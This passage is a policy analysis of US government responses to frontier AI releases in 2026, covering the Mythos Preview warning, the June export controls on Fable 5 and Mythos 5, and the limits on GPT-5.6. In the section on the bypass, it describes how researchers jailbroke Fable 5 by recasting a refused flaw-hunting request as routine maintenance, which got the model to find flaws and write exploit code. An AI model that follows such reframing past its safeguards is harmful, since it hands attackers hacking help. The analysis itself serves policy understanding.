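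The decision to withhold a model is strong evidence of danger only if companies rarely withhold harmless models. Suppose companies would withhold 60% of models that add a dangerous ability and 3% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is then 20, and an official who initially saw a 5% chance that the model added a dangerous ability should raise that estimate to about 51%. But if companies have other reasons to hold models back, and would withhold 20% of the harmless ones, the ratio is only 3 and the official should raise the estimate to about 14%.

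Anthropic may well have had other reasons. It planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out, so it wasn't giving up all revenue. Calling a product too dangerous for the public is also good publicity, and being useful to the Treasury could help a company in a dispute with the Pentagon. None of this shows the warning was insincere, but officials shouldn't have treated the decision as purely a sacrifice.

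Withholding a model also makes it harder to correct a mistaken impression. When a company puts a model on sale, thousands of users soon discover what it can't do. But only government testers and a few dozen chosen organizations could try Mythos Preview. Anthropic had described some flaws in detail because developers had already patched them, so outsiders could at least examine those.

Officials may even have influenced the decision to hold back the public release. Hassett told Fox News on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to wait until officials had figured everything out. Anthropic presented the limited release as its own decision and mentioned only "ongoing discussions" with the government. If officials asked for the delay, it was partly a government restriction, and it came before any independent results were public. But Hassett may have been claiming credit for a decision the company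 had already made.

A clearer case followed at the end of the month. Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed giving the model to more organizations. TheWrap adds that the administration had reportedly asked Anthropic to pause the expansion. Any pause was temporary, because by June Anthropic had extended access to more companies and other countries. AISI's first results had been public for about two weeks when the opposition became known, so officials could have based it on measurements, but it is unclear whether they did.

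GPT-5.5 offers a rough test of how much withholding Mythos mattered. It scored about as well as the early Mythos Preview, but OpenAI released it commercially. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes Mythos as the first model to trigger panic, and GPT-5.5 as now matching its capabilities. The reports on these weeks describe no similar summons of bankers over GPT-5.5. This fits the hypothesis that impressions determine which models get attention, but it is weak evidence because Bessent and Powell had already warned the banks about similar models and had little reason to repeat the warning a few weeks later.

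### How the order nearly failed

Much of what the White House considered in May was older than Mythos Preview, as Kingdon's theory would predict. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. One source said officials had been working on the plan before Anthropic's announcement. President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, had already required developers to give the government their internal safety test results.

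The announcement does seem to have made such ideas acceptable to an administration that had opposed them. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The next day Hassett went much further, suggesting in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) that companies might release future models only after the models have "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

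The measurements also became more worrying. On 13 May, AISI announced that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's simulated networks (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Trump planned to sign an order eight days later.

The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly raised concerns that voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Trump gave much the same reason in public.

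Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also spoke to Trump in the last hours. Musk denied pressing for the delay, according to PYMNTS. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation". The industry was divided, and Semafor reports that OpenAI supported the order.

None of these reported objections was about what the models could do. AISI's latest results and six weeks of alarm should both have helped the order, but it was cancelled anyway, so neither was decisive. Commercial interests and Trump's dislike of regulation explain the cancellation better. Tech Policy Press describes a faction that had been losing the internal debate for five weeks and reversed it overnight with a rush of phone calls.

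Alarm still helps explain why some officials kept pushing. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent was privately alarmed by the slow progress and thought a senior White House cyber official wasn't moving quickly enough. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that Bessent's outsized role after Mythos may also explain why the draft order put the Treasury in charge of coordinating the repair of software flaws, a job that would more naturally belong to CISA or NIST.

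Trump signed the order on 2 June, without a ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. The main known change was to the period of early government access, which the order limits to 30 days. German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* says the White House shortened it from 90 days. A shorter period addresses the objection about delay, so bargaining is a more likely explanation for the final text than new evidence about the models.

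### The contents of the 2 June order

Much of the official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own defenses. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening federal networks, and the Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The attorney general was to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

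Section 3, on frontier models, gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified benchmarking process to assess models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA. NIST, which houses CAISI, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the order doesn't name it among those consulted on whether a model is covered.

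The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

Just Security points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though some press reports described them as a review before public release. The order doesn't say how long those partners may have the model to themselves. A developer that cooperates fully could therefore delay public release by much more than 30 days.

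Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The section gives officials no power to block a model, and the order sets no penalty for staying out. A month earlier, Hassett had compared the plan to drug approval, which a company must get before it can sell a drug.

Although participation is voluntary, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to other developers' models. But CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says the order may change little in practice, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models.

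The order is evidence against the claim that impressions determine how severe a measure is. After the most alarming AI announcement of the year so far, the White House chose a voluntary process, although the president was free to propose something stricter. It also used a measured threshold to identify the models that matter, regardless of how dramatically they were announced. But meeting that threshold leads only to an invitation, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats equally capable models alike, because the benchmark is classified.

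The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the framework. The government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, ten days after the order was issued.

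## The June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order on frontier models. Both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. It put Fable 5 on general sale with filters that block dangerous hacking requests and, as a precaution, many harmless ones. The Commerce Department placed both models under export controls on 12 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. While they were in force, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, although no public report described anyone getting past that model's safeguards.

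### From a phone call to a shutdown

Officials knew Fable 5 was coming. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic says it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An administration official complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic did know, but it had said publicly at launch that some bypasses were likely, so the government could have known too.

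Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with more than half a dozen people. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's Andy Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies, which Axios doesn't name, called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

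Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Bessent met on Friday with the White House chief of staff and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to decide what to do. A White House official said they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it didn't describe. Dario Amodei argued over three calls that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same things. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

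US officials may have intended the total shutdown, even though the order covered only foreign nationals. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports a US official's account of a call that night, in which Amodei told Lutnick that the order effectively meant taking the models offline and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If this account is accurate, we can treat the full severity of the shutdown as the officials' choice.

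### What the bypass showed

Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 some software with known flaws. The model refused to look for the flaws when they asked directly, but it found some when they presented the job as routine maintenance. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

In its defense, Anthropic reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and names its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also tried eight models on the one exploit demonstration, and all eight reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models. That result covers a single exploit, so it doesn't show that Haiku could have found everything in Amazon's report. Anthropic had the most to gain from this result, and it doesn't say how many attempts each model needed or how much help each had in knowing where to look.

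Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. The company asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles, to review Amazon's report. She wasn't being paid, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted in Willison (2026). Moussouris concluded that the model was doing what defenders need, and that any attempt to stop this would only make the model worse for defense. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes an open letter with about 100 signatures, organized by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos. The signatories thought Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Some of them worked for Anthropic's competitors, including Google, which makes the letter more persuasive. But security professionals lose a useful tool when a model goes offline, and it's unclear how many signatories had read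 Amazon's report.

On whether the demonstration gave attackers anything new, the experts and Anthropic have much the better case.

The administration had a different concern, which David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, set out on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks objected that the bypass defeated the guardrails separating a consumer product from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. On this view, it hardly matters that the flaws were minor. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that jailbreaks exposing the dangerous abilities would soon follow. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* agrees that if Fable's safeguards are easy to bypass, its release could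 be a national security risk large enough to justify intervention.

Testing Haiku 4.5 can't answer this worry, because jailbreaking Fable 5 might give users the capabilities of Mythos 5, which no jailbreak of Haiku could do. The relevant evidence is how far the bypass got, and Anthropic says it reached only the precautionary margin of harmless requests. No tester had found a universal jailbreak when the company redeployed the model. This is a good answer if the margin works as Anthropic describes, but outsiders can't check where the margin ends.

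The worry also applied to other companies. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that AISI had found a broader bypass of GPT-5.5 within hours of starting work on it, and that model stayed on sale. Officials could reply that GPT-5.5 had fewer dangerous capabilities to expose. That reply depends on how much more capable Mythos 5 was, so even the argument about safeguards rests on a judgment about capability.

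Sacks also said that Amodei had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly". A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts may be fairly accurate if officials wanted the model offline that afternoon and Anthropic wanted to discuss the evidence first. Sacks isn't a neutral witness either, since he had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the previous October. He said his account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

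### What the government tested

A month later, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks of the model itself and, when pressed about who had done so, pointed to CAISI.

The government had very little time for a new evaluation. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and the deadline came early on Friday afternoon. The NSA could have checked whether Amazon's method worked in that time, but a careful comparison with other models would normally take longer. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was apparent that the issue needed addressing, so it is unclear whether the tests came before or after the order.

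Kessler may have meant earlier evaluations, since Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. But officials didn't stop the release on 9 June after those tests. The main publicly known change by 12 June was Amazon's demonstration, so even if officials had good measurements, these don't explain why they acted that Friday.

CAISI's conclusions are known only at second hand. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The US official who spoke to Axios said CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and demanded more. CAISI could have thought the safeguards very strong overall and still wanted one gap closed, but an emergency shutdown is harder to justify if CAISI thought the original safeguards were that strong.

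News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter, confirms Anthropic's complaint that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the people who prepared them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had evaluated every model against one standard. Kessler's reported testimony included none of this information.

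The question about a single standard matters most for the hypothesis, because if Commerce had tested Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 the same way and found a large gap, the order would look much more like a response to scores.

### GPT-5.6 and the bar Mythos had set

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. It calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, though Hassett had claimed something similar about Mythos Preview in April. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,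 told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer". OpenAI confirmed that it had shown the government what the models could do and was limiting the launch at the government's request.

CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) cites a source who said that OpenAI and the administration both considered the new model "on par" with Mythos. That comparison mattered because, around the time of the shutdown, an administration official had already told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. The official said other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set.

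The government had no agreed score to apply, because the classified benchmark that Trump had ordered on 2 June wasn't due until August. "Mythos level" could still be shorthand for a set of scores. OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities to officials, so they probably saw some results, and comparing a new model with the strongest known one is sensible.

Another OpenAI model makes it harder to believe that the bar was based on measured capability. On 22 June the company updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards for security work. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Axios asked the White House why this release could go ahead while Anthropic's models remained under export controls, and got no answer (*White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, 2026). In May, a source had already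 described an earlier version as roughly on par with Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

The scores don't prove that the two models were equally dangerous. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is saturated, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Officials with results from harder tests may have had good reason to treat the two models differently. But access doesn't explain why Mythos 5 needed a license and GPT-5.5-Cyber didn't, since OpenAI had offered its model to vetted defenders and Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 to selected partners.

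GPT-5.6 consisted of three models of different strength, Sol, Terra and Luna. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes Sol, the strongest, as comparable to Mythos 5. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, yet at first only approved partners could use Terra. A capability threshold would have restricted Sol but not Terra. OpenAI may have preferred to launch the three models together, so this is only weak evidence that officials were responding to the GPT-5.6 name rather than to evaluation scores.

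Evaluation results and perceived capability probably both contributed. OpenAI's results probably persuaded officials that GPT-5.6 belonged in the same category as Mythos, but the restrictions that followed from this had much more to do with the alarm since April than with any threshold.

### Whether politics explains the order

There are good reasons to suspect that the order was retaliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An official told Axios that some colleagues had wanted to give Anthropic a chance and now felt, "They screwed us."

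Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but they would probably have denied it even if there were one. The administration's earlier behavior is better evidence that officials did not mainly want to punish Anthropic. Bessent and the White House chief of staff had worked to repair relations with the company after the Pentagon's break with it, and the government had approved a list of 111 organizations that were to receive Mythos. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the order came just as the dispute was easing in parts of the government.

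A more recent grievance fits the facts better. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 organizations to the list. One was a South Korean telecom company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it cut off the company's access as soon as the government asked. Some accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this, a couple of weeks before it used them. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

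*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) likewise reports that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised the subject when the two discussed the jailbreak.

Worry about foreign access explains two parts of the order that the bypass doesn't. Amazon had tested Fable 5, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which never depended on the same safeguards because only chosen partners could use it. The order also restricted people by nationality, even though an American could use the jailbreak just as easily. If this explanation is right, officials had wanted to restrict Mythos for weeks, and Amazon's report gave them an opportunity to do it. Perceived capability could still have driven the restrictions, because foreign access to Mythos alarmed only people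 who thought Mythos was exceptional. But that belief may have rested on good classified evidence.

These cases suggest that a company's cooperation may affect the severity of a restriction more than its model's scores or the alarm the model causes. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites officials who called export controls a last resort after hours of asking. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 and received only a request.

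### Amazon and the banks

Amazon competed with Anthropic and sold access to its models. It had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Cai and Haslett cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. This makes a planned attack on a rival less likely, as does Jassy's reported warning about every company's models. If the report of that warning is accurate, officials turned a general concern into a measure against one company. However, the account of the calls came from two sources familiar with Amazon, which had an interest in appearing even-handed.

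Fear for the financial system helps explain why Treasury Secretary Bessent took up the warning. He had led the response to Mythos since April, largely because of the threat to banks, and White House officials sent Jassy to him rather than to CAISI. After two months of dealing with that threat, he was probably more alarmed by a jailbreak than someone who tests for them routinely would have been. But nobody has reported that Amazon's finding threatened a bank, and the same fear should have applied to any model with similar abilities.

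### The legal tool

Rasser blames the lack of milder tools. Officials used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce immediately impose a license requirement on one company without public notice or comment. Kessler testified that these letters, unlike license applications, don't need sign-off from other departments.

The law probably doesn't authorize restrictions this broad. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China, and applied it to citizens of every foreign country, even allies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Using Fable 5 is much like using cloud computing, which Commerce has traditionally treated as a service outside these rules. An Anthropic customer made a similar argument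 in a lawsuit on 23 June.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and thinks the legal framework is plausible on its face. Export law also covers information needed to develop controlled products, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberattack might count as an export. But he notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it already.

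The lack of a proper statute explains why the government used export controls, but not why it used them so broadly. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again and exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms. He could presumably have included similar exemptions on 12 June, when the order locked out some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards. He could also have left out Mythos 5 or allowed more than 90 minutes.

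### Timing, severity and reversal

The four releases make a rough comparison possible.

| Model | Intended users | Reported trigger | Government measure | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General public | Amazon's bypass | License for all foreign nationals | Lifted 30 June |
| Mythos 5 | Selected partners | The same bypass; suspected Chinese access to Mythos | The same order | Partly lifted 26 June, fully 30 June |
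| GPT-5.5-Cyber, June update | Vetted defenders | None | None reported | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.6 | General public | Thought "on par" with Mythos | Request to limit release | Limits lifted by 8 July |

The best evidence for the hypothesis is the timing. Officials had months of information about Mythos, took part in testing before Fable 5's launch and let the launch proceed, then acted within about a day of hearing about a vivid demonstration. The NSA had already pushed for controls, so the demonstration may have affected only when they were imposed. Still, it seems to have prompted action that the NSA's push had not. With GPT-5.6, by contrast, officials asked for limits after seeing its capabilities, before anyone had demonstrated a jailbreak.

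The severity of the restrictions is harder to attribute to impressions of capability. Officials reportedly considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos but restricted it much less severely. The known differences are that OpenAI cooperated, officials trusted the company more, the model hadn't been released yet, and nobody had reported a bypass. A single case can't show which of these mattered. Measured capability alone can't explain the difference either, unless officials had unpublished results showing that GPT-5.6 was clearly weaker than Mythos.

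Officials seem to have had reasons for the order beyond believing that the demonstration showed a new ability. Anthropic told them on 12 June that other models could do the same things, and about 100 experts supported that claim within days. If that belief had been their only reason, officials should then have relaxed the order or explained why the comparison was wrong. Instead, talks reached an impasse on 16 June, and Fable 5 stayed offline for two more weeks.

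Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find the same flaws, and that a filter aimed at one known technique does nothing about undiscovered ones. The filter was therefore what officials needed if they were worried about the demonstration itself, but only a narrow repair if they were worried that the bypass revealed a general weakness in the safeguards.

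Test results had some influence at this stage, since CAISI and the NSA tested the changes and sent Anthropic back to improve them rather than accept the company's assurances. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help test them. Lutnick could cite these commitments as well as the filter, and he never said publicly which test result would have been good enough.

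There is even less of a record for GPT-5.6. When the limits ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quoted a White House official who disputed that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", because the company had never needed permission. That may be legally correct, but nine days later Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. Companies had already seen from the shutdown of Fable 5 what those tools could do.

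## Comparing responses with measurements across episodes

The June restrictions came from a single administration, which had been quarreling with one of the two companies for most of the year. Other episodes can show whether governments usually behave this way.

The table covers twelve episodes. Some are included because a government reacted strongly to a new technology, others because a developer or tester reported a dangerous ability and governments seemed to do very little. One episode is about cloning, to check whether the pattern is specific to AI. The table counts days from the first public news to the first official measure, unless it gives another starting point.

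| Episode | What people saw | What was known from tests | Who acted | Days | Measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly the sheep, 1997 | A clone of an adult animal | One success, 277 failures | President Clinton | About 9 | No federal money for human cloning | Ethics |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | A fluent chatbot, then a data leak | Exam and benchmark scores | Italy's privacy regulator | 120 (10 after the leak) | Halt to using Italians' data | Privacy, no age checks |
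| Biology questions, 2024 | No public event | Models beat PhD-level experts | Nobody known | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | A cheap Chinese rival to OpenAI | About level with OpenAI's o1 | Italy's privacy regulator, then other governments | 10 | Halt to using Italians' data; bans on official devices | Privacy, security |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic adding safeguards | Weapons threshold not ruled out | Nobody known | – | – | – |
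| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI adding safeguards | Treated as "High" in biology | Nobody known | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, early 2026 | An ordinary launch | Treated as "High" in hacking | Nobody known | – | – | – |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A model too dangerous to sell | Anthropic's own scores | Treasury, Federal Reserve, White House | 0 (about 22 for the White House) | Warning to banks; objection to wider access | Hacking risk; later also computing power |
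| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | An ordinary launch | Scores close to the early Mythos Preview | Nobody known | – | – | – |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A jailbreak | Tests of safeguards before launch | Commerce Department | 3 | Export license | National security |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | A preview for officials | OpenAI's results | White House | Before release | Request to limit release | Security |
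| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | A break-in at another company | OpenAI's incident reports | California | 118 | Lawsuit | Deception, poor safeguards |

### Dolly the sheep

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep from an adult animal's cell. Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that biologists had believed the DNA of a fully developed animal couldn't produce a copy of it. The announcement was a clear example of a perceived jump. A year earlier, their institute had announced two lambs cloned from embryo cells, which caused much less excitement.

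According to Congressional Digest's *Recent Action on Human Cloning Legislation* (1998), President Clinton asked a national bioethics commission on 24 February to study the matter and report within 90 days. On 4 March, eight days into the review, he banned federal funding for human cloning. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research* adds that he asked private scientists to hold off voluntarily, and that news of two cloned monkeys in Oregon had arrived since the review began. In *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997), Clinton said he imposed the ban because the technology raised "profound ethical issues".

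So far this fits the hypothesis very well. A single cloned animal, Dolly, prompted a restriction within days, while the experts the president had asked for advice were still at work. EBSCO's *Clinton Rejects Federal Support for Human Cloning* reports that the commission noted 277 failed attempts before Dolly, which makes the success rate about 0.4%. Judged by that rate alone, human cloning was a long way off.

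But with cloning, a low success rate is an argument for the restriction. Each failure in a human trial could mean a lost pregnancy or a sick child, so a technique that fails 277 times is worse than one that fails twice. The commission drew the same conclusion. Human Genome News' *President's Bill Would Prohibit Human Cloning* (1997) reports that it called an attempt to clone a human premature and unacceptably risky, and that Clinton then announced a bill to outlaw human cloning. He announced it on 9 June, 97 days after the funding ban.

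The alarm therefore explains the first measure much better than the second. The first measure was also mild, because Clinton was only closing loopholes in an existing ban. In 1994 the administration had barred the National Institutes of Health from paying for the creation of human embryos for research, and Congress had extended that ban twice. Seachrist reports that officials saw loopholes because the existing rules didn't explicitly cover embryos created for implantation and didn't apply to every federal agency. The much harsher general prohibition was proposed only after an expert assessment, and Congress never passed it.

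### Italy's privacy regulator

The grounds for Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT, which is often listed among government restrictions on AI, had little to do with the model's capabilities. On 30 March, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, told OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, let the chatbot give false information about people, and didn't check users' ages. It also cited a leak ten days earlier that had exposed some users' conversations and payment details.

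OpenAI closed ChatGPT in Italy and reopened it on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check, and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. These changes did not make the model less capable.

Perceived capability may still have brought ChatGPT to the regulator's attention, since the order came 16 days after OpenAI released GPT-4, amid heavy press coverage. But the Garante had taken the same step in February against Replika, a companion chatbot that was not considered a frontier system. That makes it more likely that the regulator was simply applying privacy law to chatbots.

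The perceived jump was enormous for DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. A week later, DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's US download chart, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. By DeepSeek's own results, R1 was about as good at mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1, which had been on sale since December, so it hadn't moved the frontier. People were surprised that a Chinese company had come so close, apparently at low cost, and had given the weights away.

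On 30 January, the Garante blocked DeepSeek from using Italians' data after the company responded to its questions by denying that European law applied to it. Australia banned the app from government devices on 4 February, and South Korea suspended new downloads in mid-February. These governments cited privacy or security, mostly because the app sent users' data to China.

The scope of the restrictions is good evidence that governments meant the reasons they gave. The measures applied to DeepSeek's own app and service, but anyone could still download the weights, and Microsoft was offering R1 on its own servers before the end of January. A government that feared what R1 could do might at least have asked domestic companies to stop hosting it.

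The R1 episode is only weak evidence that impressions direct attention. Regulators looked at the app within days because it had become famous, and it had become famous because people thought it was a leap in capability. But it had also gained millions of users, which is a good reason for a privacy regulator to look. American government testers didn't publish an evaluation of DeepSeek's models until the end of September, eight months after the first bans. They found the models behind their American competitors, but their evaluation came too late to guide the governments that acted in January and February.

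### Thresholds that few people noticed

If measurements drive restrictions, officials should respond when a model reaches a dangerous level even if the public doesn't notice. Two announcements in 2025 seem to test this. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level, which it reserves for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make, for example, biological weapons. On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, and for the first time treated a product as "High" in biological capability.

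Both companies put their products on sale the same day, and no government is known to have restricted either one. Officials who did nothing were ignoring a warning rather than a measured danger, because neither company had established that its model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic said it was taking precautions because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the relevant level. OpenAI said much the same about its agent, and added that it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

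AISI had firmer results. It asks models more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with PhDs score about 38%. Models first beat that score at the start of 2024. AISI also found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean a success rate of about 34% with a model. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory, but this kind of help is close to what the companies' thresholds cover, and no known restriction followed.

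Hacking is the best capability to compare, because it is what alarmed officials in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that the company had already treated two earlier models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, as "High" in cybersecurity. Both came out in the months before Mythos Preview, under the same president and Treasury secretary, but nobody has reported that Bessent summoned bankers over either.

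Senior officials' inaction could mean that they ignore a threshold unless something dramatic also happens, but it has at least three other possible explanations.

One explanation is that the thresholds were working. A company that reaches a threshold must add safeguards, and if the safeguards are good enough, a government has nothing left to do. This is probably the best defense of officials who did nothing in 2025.

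The "High" level is also broad. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network, but neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor GPT-5.4 did. Officials who waited for a stronger model may have been using a higher threshold of their own, written or unwritten.

The third explanation is that restrictions follow only when somebody powerful feels threatened. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that the Treasury secretary became more active on AI after financial institutions warned that advanced models could endanger critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve systems that banks use to send each other money. Bank leaders had long raised similar concerns. Hospitals and virology laboratories don't have comparable access to the Treasury, so an equally large advance in biology might not have prompted a similar response. This explanation is compatible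 with the hypothesis that perceived capability jumps drive restrictions, since the banks may themselves have been reacting to a perceived jump.

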